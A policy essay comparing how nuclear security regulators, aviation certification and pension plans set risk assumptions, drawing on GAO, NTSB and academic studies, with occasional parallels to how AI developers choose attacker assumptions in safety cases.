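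This was not a formal reply to the committee. Its chair, Liam Byrne, told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that the principles echoed the committee's report. He then asked whether the companies would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham answers that he had spoken to the heads of the leading labs and that some of them thought intervention was needed.

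Burnham's third guardrail partly meets the committee's recommendation on independent verification, and he suggested that the experts might work inside the labs. The guardrails leave open who would decide how much risk is acceptable. For now, the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help. A developer that disagreed with AISI about an attacker's strength could still use its own figure.

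## Who sets the assumptions in nuclear security and aviation?

The AI laws now in force leave the developer to decide how skilled, rich and persistent to assume its attackers are. In American nuclear security, the government sets these assumptions. Aviation regulators took a looser approach. They included an assumption about how quickly a crew reacts to a fault in their guidance, and manufacturers based their safety assessments on it.

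### The attacker that American plants must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, defines a "design basis threat", the attacker that a site must be able to defend against. The NRC says its regulations have contained one since 1979. They cover theft of material for a weapon and sabotage that would release radiation, which is the main concern at power plants.

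eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the online text of section 73.1 of the federal regulations, gives a short public description of the saboteurs. They have military training and are willing to die. They may attack in several groups from several directions, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. They may also bring a bomb by land or water, or attack the plant's computers.

The regulation does not state the number of attackers, the size of the bomb or the full list of weapons. Operators receive these details, but the NRC withholds them from the public because they could help someone plan an attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that this secrecy made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubted that the assumed attacker was strong enough.

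The operator still designs the barriers, hires the guards and writes a security plan, which the NRC must approve before the plant can run. If AI worked this way, a developer would write its own safety case, but a regulator would set how strong an attacker the case must assume.

The NRC then tests the plan with mock attacks. Under the U.S. Code (2014), it must evaluate each site at least every three years and limit any conflict of interest that could affect the result. At the time of GAO's audit, a professional team usually attacked a site three times over three days, using lasers instead of bullets. The team tried to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation, and was limited to the weapons, tactics and number of attackers in the design basis threat.

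At one site GAO watched, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises, and in two they may have reached their targets. In two exercises, guards left their outdoor posts once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, which left a hole in the perimeter uncovered. This was a sensible way to pass the test, but in a real attack, one additional attacker could have come through that hole. The operator spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and then defended the site adequately.

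The guards had learned the parameter, which is a risk with any fixed number. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself is essentially limited to attacks that resemble the design basis threat. All 65 sites in the country prepared for the same attacker, so an error in defining that attacker would have weakened security at every site.

The design basis threat is also weaker than the strongest attack the NRC can imagine. A rule from 1967 exempts operators from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was originally about a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The design basis threat also excludes attacks from the air, although plants must prepare to limit the damage. Federal, state and local authorities are responsible for threats beyond it, so the definition divides responsibility between the operator and the government. AI safety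 cases have no such division. If a developer leaves state hackers out of its case, no authority automatically becomes responsible for defending against them.

### How the NRC revised the threat after 2001

The NRC had strengthened the design basis threat once before, adding a vehicle bomb after a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. After September 11, 2001, its threat analysts began a larger revision. For each weapon or tactic, they asked who had used it, where, how often and against what kind of target.

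Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so they extrapolated the number of attackers from the size of terrorist cells around the world. They decided against a larger number partly because a bigger group would be more likely to get caught, and they judged that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily converge on one plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information that contradicted this assessment, but stressed how uncertain it was.

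In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to three main parts of it.

| Part of the draft | NEI's objection | What the analysts then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, police would probably notice it, and some sites had no room for barriers far enough away | The smaller size that NEI had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
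| Weapons | One would make the plants' ballistic shields obsolete, and another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropped several, but kept one that NEI opposed | Dropped two more, including that one |
| Violent insider | The industry knew of no cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but let operators reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |

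NEI's objections mix arguments about the attacker, such as whether terrorists are likely to use a large bomb, with arguments about the plant, such as whether a site has room for barriers. The room available at a site has no bearing on what terrorists can do. A regulator may have good reasons to consider cost, but if it lets cost change the assumed bomb size, that figure is no longer an estimate of the threat alone.

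GAO objected that the same analysts had both assessed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments. These analysts had made changes the industry wanted, although the intelligence had not changed. GAO did not show that the industry had caused the changes, but thought the process made them appear to be based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against. GAO also compared the NRC's design basis threat with the Department of Energy's for similar facilities. The two agencies had used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist cells and vehicle bombs, but the department's version included several weapons that the NRC's did not.

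The five-member commission made the final decision by majority vote. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what a private security force can reasonably be expected to face, but found that they had no agreed criteria for judging this. They removed two weapons despite strong evidence for including them. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commission's summary of its decision gave no reason for removing them. One commissioner thought they were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to find out whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them.

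One commissioner proposed keeping the larger vehicle bomb as the standard and exempting sites without enough land. This seems to me a better way to compromise, 

because the estimate of the attacker would have stayed intact and anyone with access to the file could have counted the exemptions. The majority instead put the compromise into the number itself, where nobody could separate it from the intelligence.

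Industry lobbying may have reduced the increase in the threat, but the revised version still had more attackers and a larger vehicle bomb than the old one. NEI estimated that plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security since the 2001 attacks.

### The commission's reply

NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. To save time after September 11, they had collected comments while the analysis was still under way, but they had since gone back to doing the two in sequence. The commission resisted explicit criteria because they could restrict its discretion, and it thought the commissioners' written votes were enough explanation. GAO replied that it wanted general definitions, not detailed rules.

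GAO later recorded all three of its recommendations as implemented. The threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before they hear from the industry, and a different branch evaluates the industry's comments first. In 2007, NRC's final rule, *Design Basis Threat*, turned requirements similar to the secret 2003 orders into a general regulation. It added cyberattacks and waterborne bombs to the public text and clarified that the "enemy" exemption covers attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The rule does part of what GAO had asked for, but it is less clear that it helps a commissioner decide what private guards can reasonably face.

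### Changing the test instead of the attacker

A public body can loosen its own standards, as legislators have sometimes done with pension assumptions. In May 2025 the president issued an executive order directing the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. The changes that followed mostly concern how plants prepare for the attacker and how their readiness is checked.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Operators will then run the exercises while the NRC observes. NRC staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, but the commissioners chose one. The NRC will still choose the target and says it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios. It will stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective".

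Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that operators know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic, and that both sides will learn more if nobody is trying to win. GAO had noticed that attacks in the old exercises followed the same daily schedule and typically began soon after the agreed window opened, so the guards could guess when to expect them. But an operator that helps plan the attack knows more than the start time, and without the labels it will be harder to tell which sites failed.

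Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, compares the new exercises to professional wrestling in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*. He argues that they create conflicts of interest that the law tells the NRC to prevent. The law lets the NRC decide which precautions are necessary, so the exercises may well be legal, but that doesn't settle whether approving the scenario is enough of a precaution.

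A rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would go further. It keeps the design basis threat as the standard that plants must meet, but removes the minimum of ten armed responders per site. Operators could rely partly on the police, or entirely on them if the commission approves. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC (2026) estimates that the industry would save $557 million over 30 years, with future savings discounted at 7% a year. Lowering that one parameter to 3% nearly doubles the estimate, to $1.01 billion.

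NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. Lyman replied in Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the only aim was to save reactor owners money. He also pointed out that the NRC had recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. That office housed both the threat analysts and the branch meant to handle the industry's comments, so the separation that GAO secured now depends on whatever replaced the office. As of September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final rule for January 12, 2027.

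Even when the government defines the attacker, the standard is therefore only as strict as the test used to simulate that attacker. The same problem would arise in AI if a regulator required developers to assume an attacker with a $30,000 budget but let them decide how to simulate one.

### Britain's planning assumptions

In Britain, too, the government sets the assumptions about attackers, not the operator. It describes the attackers' capabilities in a classified document, long known as the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, a civil nuclear site needs an approved security plan. The operator writes the plan and argues that it would work against attackers with those capabilities, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether to accept the argument.

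Until 2017, operators worked from fairly detailed model standards. The regulator's Security Assessment Principles, introduced that year, set out what security must achieve and let operators propose how. This is close to a safety case in which the government fixes the attacker's strength and the operator argues everything else.

The American commission both defines the attacker and approves the plans. In Britain, the government defines the attacker and the regulator approves the plans, so the regulator can't save an operator money by assuming a weaker attacker. The government could still do so under pressure from the industry, and outsiders would have trouble finding out because the document defining the attacker is classified. GAO could trace what happened in 2003 only because it could read the secret drafts and compare them with the industry's letters.

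In Britain, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist armed police force that operators pay for, protects many of the sites. The government therefore does not have to ask how much firepower private guards can reasonably face, the question that troubled the American commissioners. It still has to decide how large a police force the operators should fund.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

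Aircraft manufacturers have to classify each possible failure by how bad its consequences would be. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. The class often depends on how the pilots respond, because an unwanted movement that is only a nuisance when they correct it at once can destroy the aircraft if they don't.

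Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which allowed about four seconds for the response, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX. Boeing therefore classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". If it had assumed a much slower response and classified the activation as "catastrophic", the permitted failure rate would have been 10,000 times lower and Boeing could not have relied on a single sensor.

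Boeing tested the failure on pilots in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that these tests reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the same fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

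The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who lost control. Their manuals did not explain the system. The Ethiopian crew had more information after the first crash, and they switched off the motor that was moving the tail. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand.

Boeing had evidence that the assumption was unsafe. The House committee reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Because the four-second figure came from official guidance, Boeing could use it without showing that it fitted the new system. If Boeing had chosen the figure itself, it would at least have had to defend it.

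The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for a new assessment of the 737 MAX that considered how all the alerts together would affect the pilots. It also wanted the FAA to look for the same weakness in other airliners. Boeing had told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models. The NTSB also asked the FAA to work with experts in human performance to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to write those methods into its rules.

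When manufacturers share an assumption, it is less likely that any of them is wrong but more likely that all of them are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each estimate has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If ten manufacturers choose independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets it wrong, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all use the regulator's figure, the chance of any error is only 10%, but an error would affect all ten. A shared figure is easier to correct, because one change fixes it for the whole industry, but someone has to be looking for the error. When manufacturers choose their own figures, one that differs from the rest at least gives the regulator a reason to look.

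Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which calls for safety assessments to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. In 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on these assessments for airliners. Under the rule, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single fault, and the aircraft must give the crew the information they need to act in time. The rule does not set a pilot response time in seconds, so the manufacturer has to justify its assumption for each system, and the FAA has to judge whether it is realistic.

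Boeing also changed the aircraft. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. A slow crew is now in much less danger, so the design's safety depends far less on anyone's estimate of how fast pilots react.

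## What happens when an interested party sets an actuarial assumption?

The nuclear plants and the 737 MAX show how an assumption can go wrong, but each is a single case. Pension plans provide statistical evidence, because thousands of American employers have had to estimate the same quantity every year, many of them with a financial interest in the answer. Researchers can therefore check whether the estimates favor those interests. On the whole they do, though the effects are often smaller than a cynic would expect, and some of the over-optimism looks sincere.

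### How a discount rate shrinks a debt

A traditional pension plan owes its members fixed payments decades ahead. To check whether the plan has enough money, an actuary divides each future payment by (1 + r)^t to get its value today, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the payment is due. At 4%, $100 owed in 20 years is worth 100 / 1.04^20, or about $46. At 7.5% it is worth about $24, so the higher rate nearly halves the plan's stated debt, even though the retiree will still receive $100.

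Suppose that the plan has $30 set aside for this payment.

| Discount rate | Stated debt today | Share of the debt that $30 covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $46 | 66% |
| 6% | $31 | 96% |
| 7.5% | $24 | 127% |

Suppose a pension fund holds $30 and owes $100 in 20 years. At an assumed return of 4% a year, the employer has to add another $16 now. At 7.5%, the fund has $6 more than it needs, and the employer can skip this year's contribution. If the investments then earn only 4%, the $30 grows to $66, and someone has to find the other $34 in year 20, when the people who chose 7.5% will probably have left.

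American public pension plans use one number, here 7.5%, both to forecast investment returns and to measure their debt. The forecast is an estimate of fact and may turn out to be right, but using the same number to measure the debt also involves a value judgment about how much risk of a shortfall to leave to future taxpayers. Suppose 7.5% is exactly the right average and returns vary independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 12%. *The Return Expectations of Public Pension Funds* (Andonov and Rauh, 2021) found about that standard deviation for these plans. A plan that sets aside $24 to pay $100 in 20 years still has roughly an even chance of falling short. It has about a one in six chance of earning less than 4.8% a year, which would leave it with $60 or less.

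Many economists therefore think that a plan should discount a promise at a rate that reflects how certain the promise is, whatever its investments may earn. *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates* (Andonov, Bauer and Cremers, 2016) explains that the law protects most pensions that public employees have already earned, so the expected return on shares and property is generally too high a rate for discounting them.

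### Who chooses the rate, and who gains

In a public pension plan, which covers the employees of a state, county or city, investment staff forecast the return, usually with help from a consultant. The plan's board then sets the discount rate after consulting its actuaries. This rate can differ from the forecast. Florida's plan reported an expected return of 7.10% in 2017 but used a discount rate of 7.50% to work out its funding.

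Andonov and colleagues looked up who sat on the boards of 113 public plans. Politicians and their appointees held about 22% of the seats as representatives of the employer. They gain from a high rate because it lowers the contributions due while they are in office. Trustees elected by plan members or serving as union leaders held 35%. Older members also gain, though less obviously, because they pay nothing extra if the investments disappoint and may get a larger pension if the investments do well. Representatives of the general public held 28% of the seats, but government officials had appointed nearly all of them. No seats are set aside for future taxpayers.

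In 1989 New York State's main pension fund, whose only trustee was the elected state comptroller, raised its assumed return from 8% to 8.75%. This cut contributions by $325 million a year and helped balance the state budget.

CalPERS, which covers California's public employees, reluctantly went in the other direction. In 2012 its actuary recommended lowering its assumed rate of return from 7.75% to 7.25%, which would have raised the state's annual pension costs by up to 4.2% of payroll. The board had rejected a smaller cut the year before because members worried about the burden on local governments. This time it lowered the rate to 7.5%, half the recommended cut. As with the vehicle bomb in the nuclear rules, cost seems to have influenced the assumption, even though a town's budget has no bearing on what shares and bonds will earn.

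Companies work under different rules. The rate at which they discount pension debts in their accounts has to stay close to the yield on high-quality bonds, but their managers choose the assumed return on the plan's investments. That choice directly affects reported profit, because each year the company subtracts the assumed return, not the actual one, from its pension costs. It may spread any difference between the two over many years. Take a company that earns $4 from its business and has $20 in its pension plan. If it raises the assumed return from 10% to 11%, its reported profit rises at once by $0.20, or 5% of what the business earns.

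### Companies with a reason to look profitable

In *Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Investment Decisions*, Bergstresser, Desai and Rauh (2004) tested whether managers use this freedom. They studied 3,247 companies with pension plans between 1991 and 2002 and looked at three situations in which a high assumption is especially useful.

Companies assumed higher returns when their pension plans were large compared with the business, so that a small change in the assumption moved profit a lot. Companies at the 90th percentile on this measure assumed returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than those at the 10th. Companies also assumed about 0.3 points more in years when they bought another company, when a high share price helps. They assumed slightly more when their chief executives cashed in stock options, by about 0.04 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the value of the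 options.

The acquisition result is weaker than it first looks, because companies that would make an acquisition five years later, but were not making one now, already assumed returns almost 0.15 percentage points higher than others did. Perhaps acquisitive companies have confident managers. When Bergstresser and colleagues compared each company only with itself at other times, the effect of an acquisition dropped to about 0.04 points. But companies usually change this assumption in steps of a quarter point, so a small average effect could come from a few deliberate increases among many companies that did nothing. For those with fairly large plans the effect was 0.06 points, which is consistent with companies raising the assumption by a quarter point before one acquisition in four.

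In 2000, IBM raised the assumed return on its pension plan from 9.5% to 10%, and the plan lost about 3% that year. Nearly 5% of IBM's pre-tax income in 2000 and 2001 came from assuming 10% rather than the 9.25% it had used in the mid-1990s. By a rough estimate, the higher assumptions earned its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, between $12 million and $76 million through his stock options. But the plan had earned more than 13% in each of the five years before 2000, so IBM may simply have expected high returns to continue.

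The companies' assumptions are harder to defend as a group than individually. The median assumed return stayed at 9% throughout the 1990s while bond yields fell. By 2002, a plan with 40% of its money in shares and 60% in bonds needed its shares to return almost 16% a year to reach 9% overall. In a 2001 survey, 510 professors of finance and economics expected shares to return about 9%.

A planned release may put the same sort of pressure on an AI developer as a planned acquisition puts on a company. Too few safety cases have been published to test this in the same way yet.

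### The same debt, measured twice

Studies of this question are usually difficult because nobody knows what the honest assumption would have been. For a few years, American pension law came close to providing it by requiring companies to calculate their pension debt twice. One calculation used assumptions that companies could largely choose themselves, and it determined their normal contributions. The other used a discount rate and life expectancy that the government prescribed, and it determined the extra payments that badly underfunded plans had to make. A 2006 law ended this arrangement starting in 2008.

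In *Do Managers of U.S. Defined Benefit Pension Plan Sponsors Use Regulatory Freedom Strategically?*, Kisser, Kiff and Soto (2017) compared pension debt under companies' own assumptions with debt under the government's for 11,963 plans from 1999 to 2007. The debt was on average 10% higher under the government's assumptions. Most of the gap came from discount rates, which were about 1.7 percentage points higher when companies chose them. Some plans also used outdated mortality tables with shorter life expectancies.

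The gap alone does not prove bad faith. The law let companies use the expected return on their investments in the second calculation, and a plan that owns shares can reasonably expect to earn more than the bond yields behind the official rate, which came from government bonds at first and from corporate bonds from 2004. The gap was larger when a company needed it more, which is more telling. *Do pension plans strategically use regulatory freedom?* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, puts the gap at about 18% for plans with a quarter less money than they needed, and at almost nothing for plans with a quarter more. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, because the official debt figure is used to calculate both the shortfall and the gap. But underfunded plans also chose higher discount rates and assumed shorter lives. A pension shortfall does not make people die younger. Poor pension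 plans might be more common in industries where people do die younger, such as old heavy industry, but the pattern remained when Kisser and colleagues compared plans within an industry and when they followed the same plan over time.

Bankruptcy risk is a more respectable explanation for the pattern, but it is incomplete because the pattern also held among companies with little such risk. An investor would value the pension promises of a company close to bankruptcy at a higher discount rate, because the company may never pay them in full. The law did not intend companies to make this adjustment themselves.

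Companies that used the lenient assumptions cut their contributions by 6% to 8% of the plan's assets, so a plan with $100 million would have received $6 million to $8 million less. Kisser and colleagues found that companies put the savings into their own investments. The risk that the plan would run short shifted first to its members, then to the federal pension insurer and taxpayers.

### A rule that rewards risk

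Public plans can also raise their discount rate by changing what they own. Suppose a plan expects to earn 6.5%, then sells bonds and buys shares until it expects 7.5%. Its stated debt for the $100 promise falls from $28 to $24, about 17%, although nobody has added money to the plan and the promise is no easier to keep.

To see whether plans respond to this, Andonov and colleagues used data on more than 850 plans from 1990 to 2012. They compared American public plans with American corporate plans and with public and private plans in Canada and Europe, none of which can lower their debts in this way. Including American corporate plans helps rule out explanations peculiar to the United States, and including foreign public plans helps rule out those peculiar to government employers.

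A plan with many retired members would normally invest more cautiously, because it has to pay benefits soon. When the share of retired members rose by 10%, the comparison plans held 1.67% less in risky assets. American public plans held 5.93% more, and their discount rates were 0.75 points higher. Unlike the comparison plans, the American plans also bought more risky assets as interest rates fell. A fall of about five points in the yield on ten-year government bonds went with a 15-point increase in the share of their money in risky assets.

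Between 1993 and 2012, the average discount rate of American corporate pension plans fell from 8.2% to 4.4% along with interest rates, while American public plans stayed at about 7.5% to 8%. In 2012, $100 due in 20 years would have counted as a debt of about $42 at a typical company and about $22 at a typical state. The difference in rules between corporate and public plans was associated with a gap of more than three percentage points, whereas none of the incentives in the study of acquisitions and stock options changed an assumption by even half a point.

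American public plans also earned about half a percentage point a year less than the benchmarks for the assets they held, and plans with more retired members fell further behind. Andonov and colleagues suspect that the pressure to take risk pushed plans into investments they were not good at choosing, but accept that less skilled staff or political interference might be the cause. Plans with more politicians on the board also took more risk. Troubled plans probably did not attract the politicians, because the law often fixed the make-up of the board long ago, in some California counties in 1937.

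The return a company assumes for its pension plan can affect how the plan invests, and so the return it actually earns. According to Bergstresser and colleagues, companies that raised their assumed return by a quarter of a percentage point also seem to have moved about 5% more of their plans' money into shares, which made the higher assumption easier to justify.

### Optimism without a motive

*The Return Expectations of Institutional Investors* (2018), an early version of Andonov and Rauh's paper, found an error that, unlike most of those described so far, often did not suit the people who made it. Since 2014, American public plans have had to publish the return they expect from each type of investment. Andonov and Rauh collected these figures for 228 plans up to 2017 and found that plans that had outperformed others over the past ten years expected to keep doing so. Each extra percentage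 point of past return raised the expected return by about 0.25 points.

Plans with good past returns expected higher future returns, but the evidence suggests that better performance doesn't last. In the 2021 manuscript, Andonov and Rauh found that a plan that beat the others in one year was slightly more likely to do so the next year, but the advantage then vanished or even reversed. They found no lasting advantage at all in publicly traded shares, which make up almost half of these plans' money, yet plans with good past returns expected more from shares too.

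Self-interest explains this pattern badly. Plans with poor past returns are more likely to be short of money, so they have more reason than most to want a high assumption, yet they assumed lower returns. The effect was also about as strong among plans with relatively small debts, and it grew with the chief executive's tenure. An extra percentage point of past return added 0.20 points to the forecast under a new chief executive and 0.40 under one who had been there for 20 years. People seem to give too much weight to what they have lived through.

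Self-interest affected a different part of the same plans' forecasts, the inflation assumption. An expected return is the sum of expected inflation and a return above inflation. Plans whose governments had larger unfunded pension debts expected higher overall returns, by 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation of debt, mainly because they assumed more inflation. This is hard to attribute to differences in experience or skill, since a state's pension debt does not expose it to higher national inflation over the next 30 years. Good past returns, by contrast, had no effect on the inflation assumption and affected only the expected return above inflation.

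The 2022 journal version kept the main result, and the estimate grew to 0.30 points after adjusting for debts and past risk. It still concludes that financial pressure "cannot fully explain" why plans rely on past performance. It also still finds that debt affects the overall forecast. The early version found this effect about equally in the inflation assumption and in the assumed return above inflation, but the journal version found little sign of it in the return above inflation.

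Andonov and Rauh reported in 2018 that five investment consulting firms advised 61% of the plans in their sample, and that the clients of three of these firms relied more heavily on past returns in their forecasts than other plans did. For one firm's clients, an extra percentage point of past return added about half a point to the forecast, compared with 0.13 points for plans that used none of the five. Some consultants may tell clients what they want to hear, or plans that already believe in their own talent may pick consultants who agree. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The later version of the paper gives the finding less prominence and includes consultants only as a check on the result about chief executives, which held up after allowing for them.

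Giving the decision to someone with nothing to gain should remove a self-serving bias, but it may do little about a sincere error, since a disinterested expert who has lived through the same good decade could make the same forecast. AI developers also have short records of their own to extrapolate from. A company that has released several models without a disaster may come to believe that attackers are weak or that its filters are strong, even without pressure to meet a release date.

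Honest error and self-interest are also hard to separate in practice. Plans acted on their forecasts, which Andonov and Rauh take as evidence of sincerity. Each extra percentage point of past return went with two percentage points more in risky assets. But according to the earlier study of discounting rules, plans also have a selfish reason to buy risky assets, so buying them doesn't prove that anyone believes the forecast. Even when a mistake is honest, board members have little reason to look for it if it lowers this year's contributions.

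### What the correlations leave open

None of these researchers could assign assumptions to employers at random, so each result depends on ruling out other explanations. The extrapolation study compares plans at the same date, so it also can't detect an error that all of them share. Among the plans that reported simple yearly averages, nine out of ten expected to earn more than they had over the past decade, on average 8.2% against 6.5%. They may have been right to expect more, because that decade included the 2008 crash. The study also deals mainly with the forecasts of investment staff, which are only loosely related to the discount rates that boards adopt. In 2014, 49 plans used a 7.5% discount rate, but their expected returns ranged from 7.2% to 11.3%.

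*The elusive relation between pension discount rates and deficits* (Armitage, Gallagher and Xu, 2022) describes a problem with studies of whether companies in deficit choose higher discount rates. Researchers see a company's deficit only after it has chosen its rate. A company that uses a high rate to hide a large deficit therefore appears in the data with a small deficit, and researchers can't tell that it manipulated the rate. This may be one reason earlier studies disagree. Of those the paper lists, seven found that companies with larger deficits chose higher rates, and four found no relation or the opposite one.

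Armitage and colleagues corrected for this with British data from more than 2,500 yearly reports between 2009 and 2018. British companies must base their rate on high-quality corporate bonds but have some freedom in how they do so. When the true deficit grew, the average company hid between 25% and 45% of the increase through its choice of rate. But the motive to hide a deficit explained only the choices of companies with large deficits, at least 14% of the plan's assets. Companies with a small deficit tended to choose a rate that was too low, which exaggerated their debt. Most companies with a surplus also chose too low a rate, and the larger the surplus, the more of it they hid.

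An interested party sometimes prefers an assumption that makes its finances look worse. Armitage and colleagues cite research on American companies that were about to stop their employees from earning further pension benefits. These companies lowered their assumed rates, apparently because a plan that looks expensive is easier to close. A reviewer who checked only for rates that were too high would have missed them. The same could happen with an AI developer that wants its model to look powerful to investors or a rival's to look dangerous to regulators.

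### Where public plans stand in 2026

American public pension plans now assume lower investment returns than they did in 2015, when the average was 7.68%. In June 2026 the average was 6.88% and the median was 7.0%, according to Equable Institute (2026), a research group that follows public pensions. Seven state plans still use 7.5%, and the Chicago Transit Authority's plan uses 7.75%. The lowest figure for a plan that still admits new members is 5.25%, used by two plans in Kentucky.

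The decline was most likely caused by the long fall in interest rates. The yield on ten-year government bonds dropped from 7% in 1994 to below 2% in 2012. Public plans first responded by taking more risk, and only later lowered their assumed returns. Equable Institute notes that they took more than a decade to abandon the 8% assumption. Disappointing returns probably added to the pressure. By 2015 the typical plan had not beaten 7.68% a year over the past ten years, although NASRA, the association of state retirement administrators, defended the assumptions in *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2015) by pointing out that it had done so over the past 20 and 25 years.

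The decline has since stopped. The asset manager Wellington Management reports in *Setting ROAs for 2026* that the average assumption for public plans has levelled off at 6.9%, and that companies raised their assumptions again in 2024. Wellington still expects shares and bonds to earn less in the long run than they have over the past 50 years. Alaska's pension board considered its assumptions in June 2026 and kept the assumed return at 7.25%, according to the state's *Actuarial Experience Study* (2026).

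Recent returns have been higher than plans now assume. NCPERS's *2026 Public Retirement Systems Study* (2026), from another association of public plans, reports average returns of 7.5% a year over ten years for plans whose financial year ended in the first half of 2025. That is above today's average assumption but below the old 8%. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) puts the latest yearly return at 9.4%, against a target of 6.9%. One good year is weak evidence for a 20- or 30-year forecast, and a plan that extrapolated from it would repeat the mistake that Andonov and Rauh describe.

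Even after that year, the plans that Equable Institute tracks hold only 85% of the money they need by their own assumptions, a shortfall of $1.13 trillion. These figures imply that the plans owe about $7.5 trillion in total. If lowering the discount rate by one percentage point raised that total by 10%, a round number for illustration, the shortfall would grow to almost $1.9 trillion, even though the promised pensions would stay the same.

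## Do professional sign-off and outside review correct self-set assumptions?

Insurers and pension plans that choose their own assumptions usually need an actuary to sign the figures, an accounting firm to audit them, or a public body to review them. Some of these checks seem to reduce self-serving errors, but others have failed badly. Much depends on who pays the checker, who can dismiss them, and how soon a wrong assumption is discovered.

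| Check | Who pays the checker | Who can dismiss the checker | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life insurer's appointed actuary | The insurer | The insurer | Promises fall due, sometimes decades later |
| A property insurer's auditor and actuary | The insurer | The insurer | Claims arrive over the next few years |
| A second pension valuation | The pension plan | The pension plan | Readers can compare two figures |
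| A public review of British local pension funds | The government | The government | Unusual funds stand out from the rest |
| Florida's review of hurricane models | The state | The state | Reviewers inspect the code and watch the model run |

### One man in two jobs at Equitable Life

A life insurer collects premiums today for promises that may fall due 40 years later. In the 1990s, British law required every life insurer to appoint an actuary, who estimated what those promises would cost and advised the board on how much money to hold. Regulators also counted on this "appointed actuary" to warn them if something was wrong. The insurer hired and paid the actuary, so the system depended on actuaries being willing to report their own employer.

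Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer, sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, a minimum rate at which customers could turn their savings into a yearly income. To take an invented example, suppose a customer has saved £100,000 and the guaranteed rate is 10%, so they are entitled to £10,000 a year. If market annuity rates fall to 7%, the insurer needs about £143,000 to pay that income, so the guarantee costs it about £43,000.

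Equitable's managers assumed they could avoid this cost by paying smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee. In 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them. *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*, a Politics.co.uk article, puts the resulting liability at £1.5 billion and the number of people who lost money at around 800,000.

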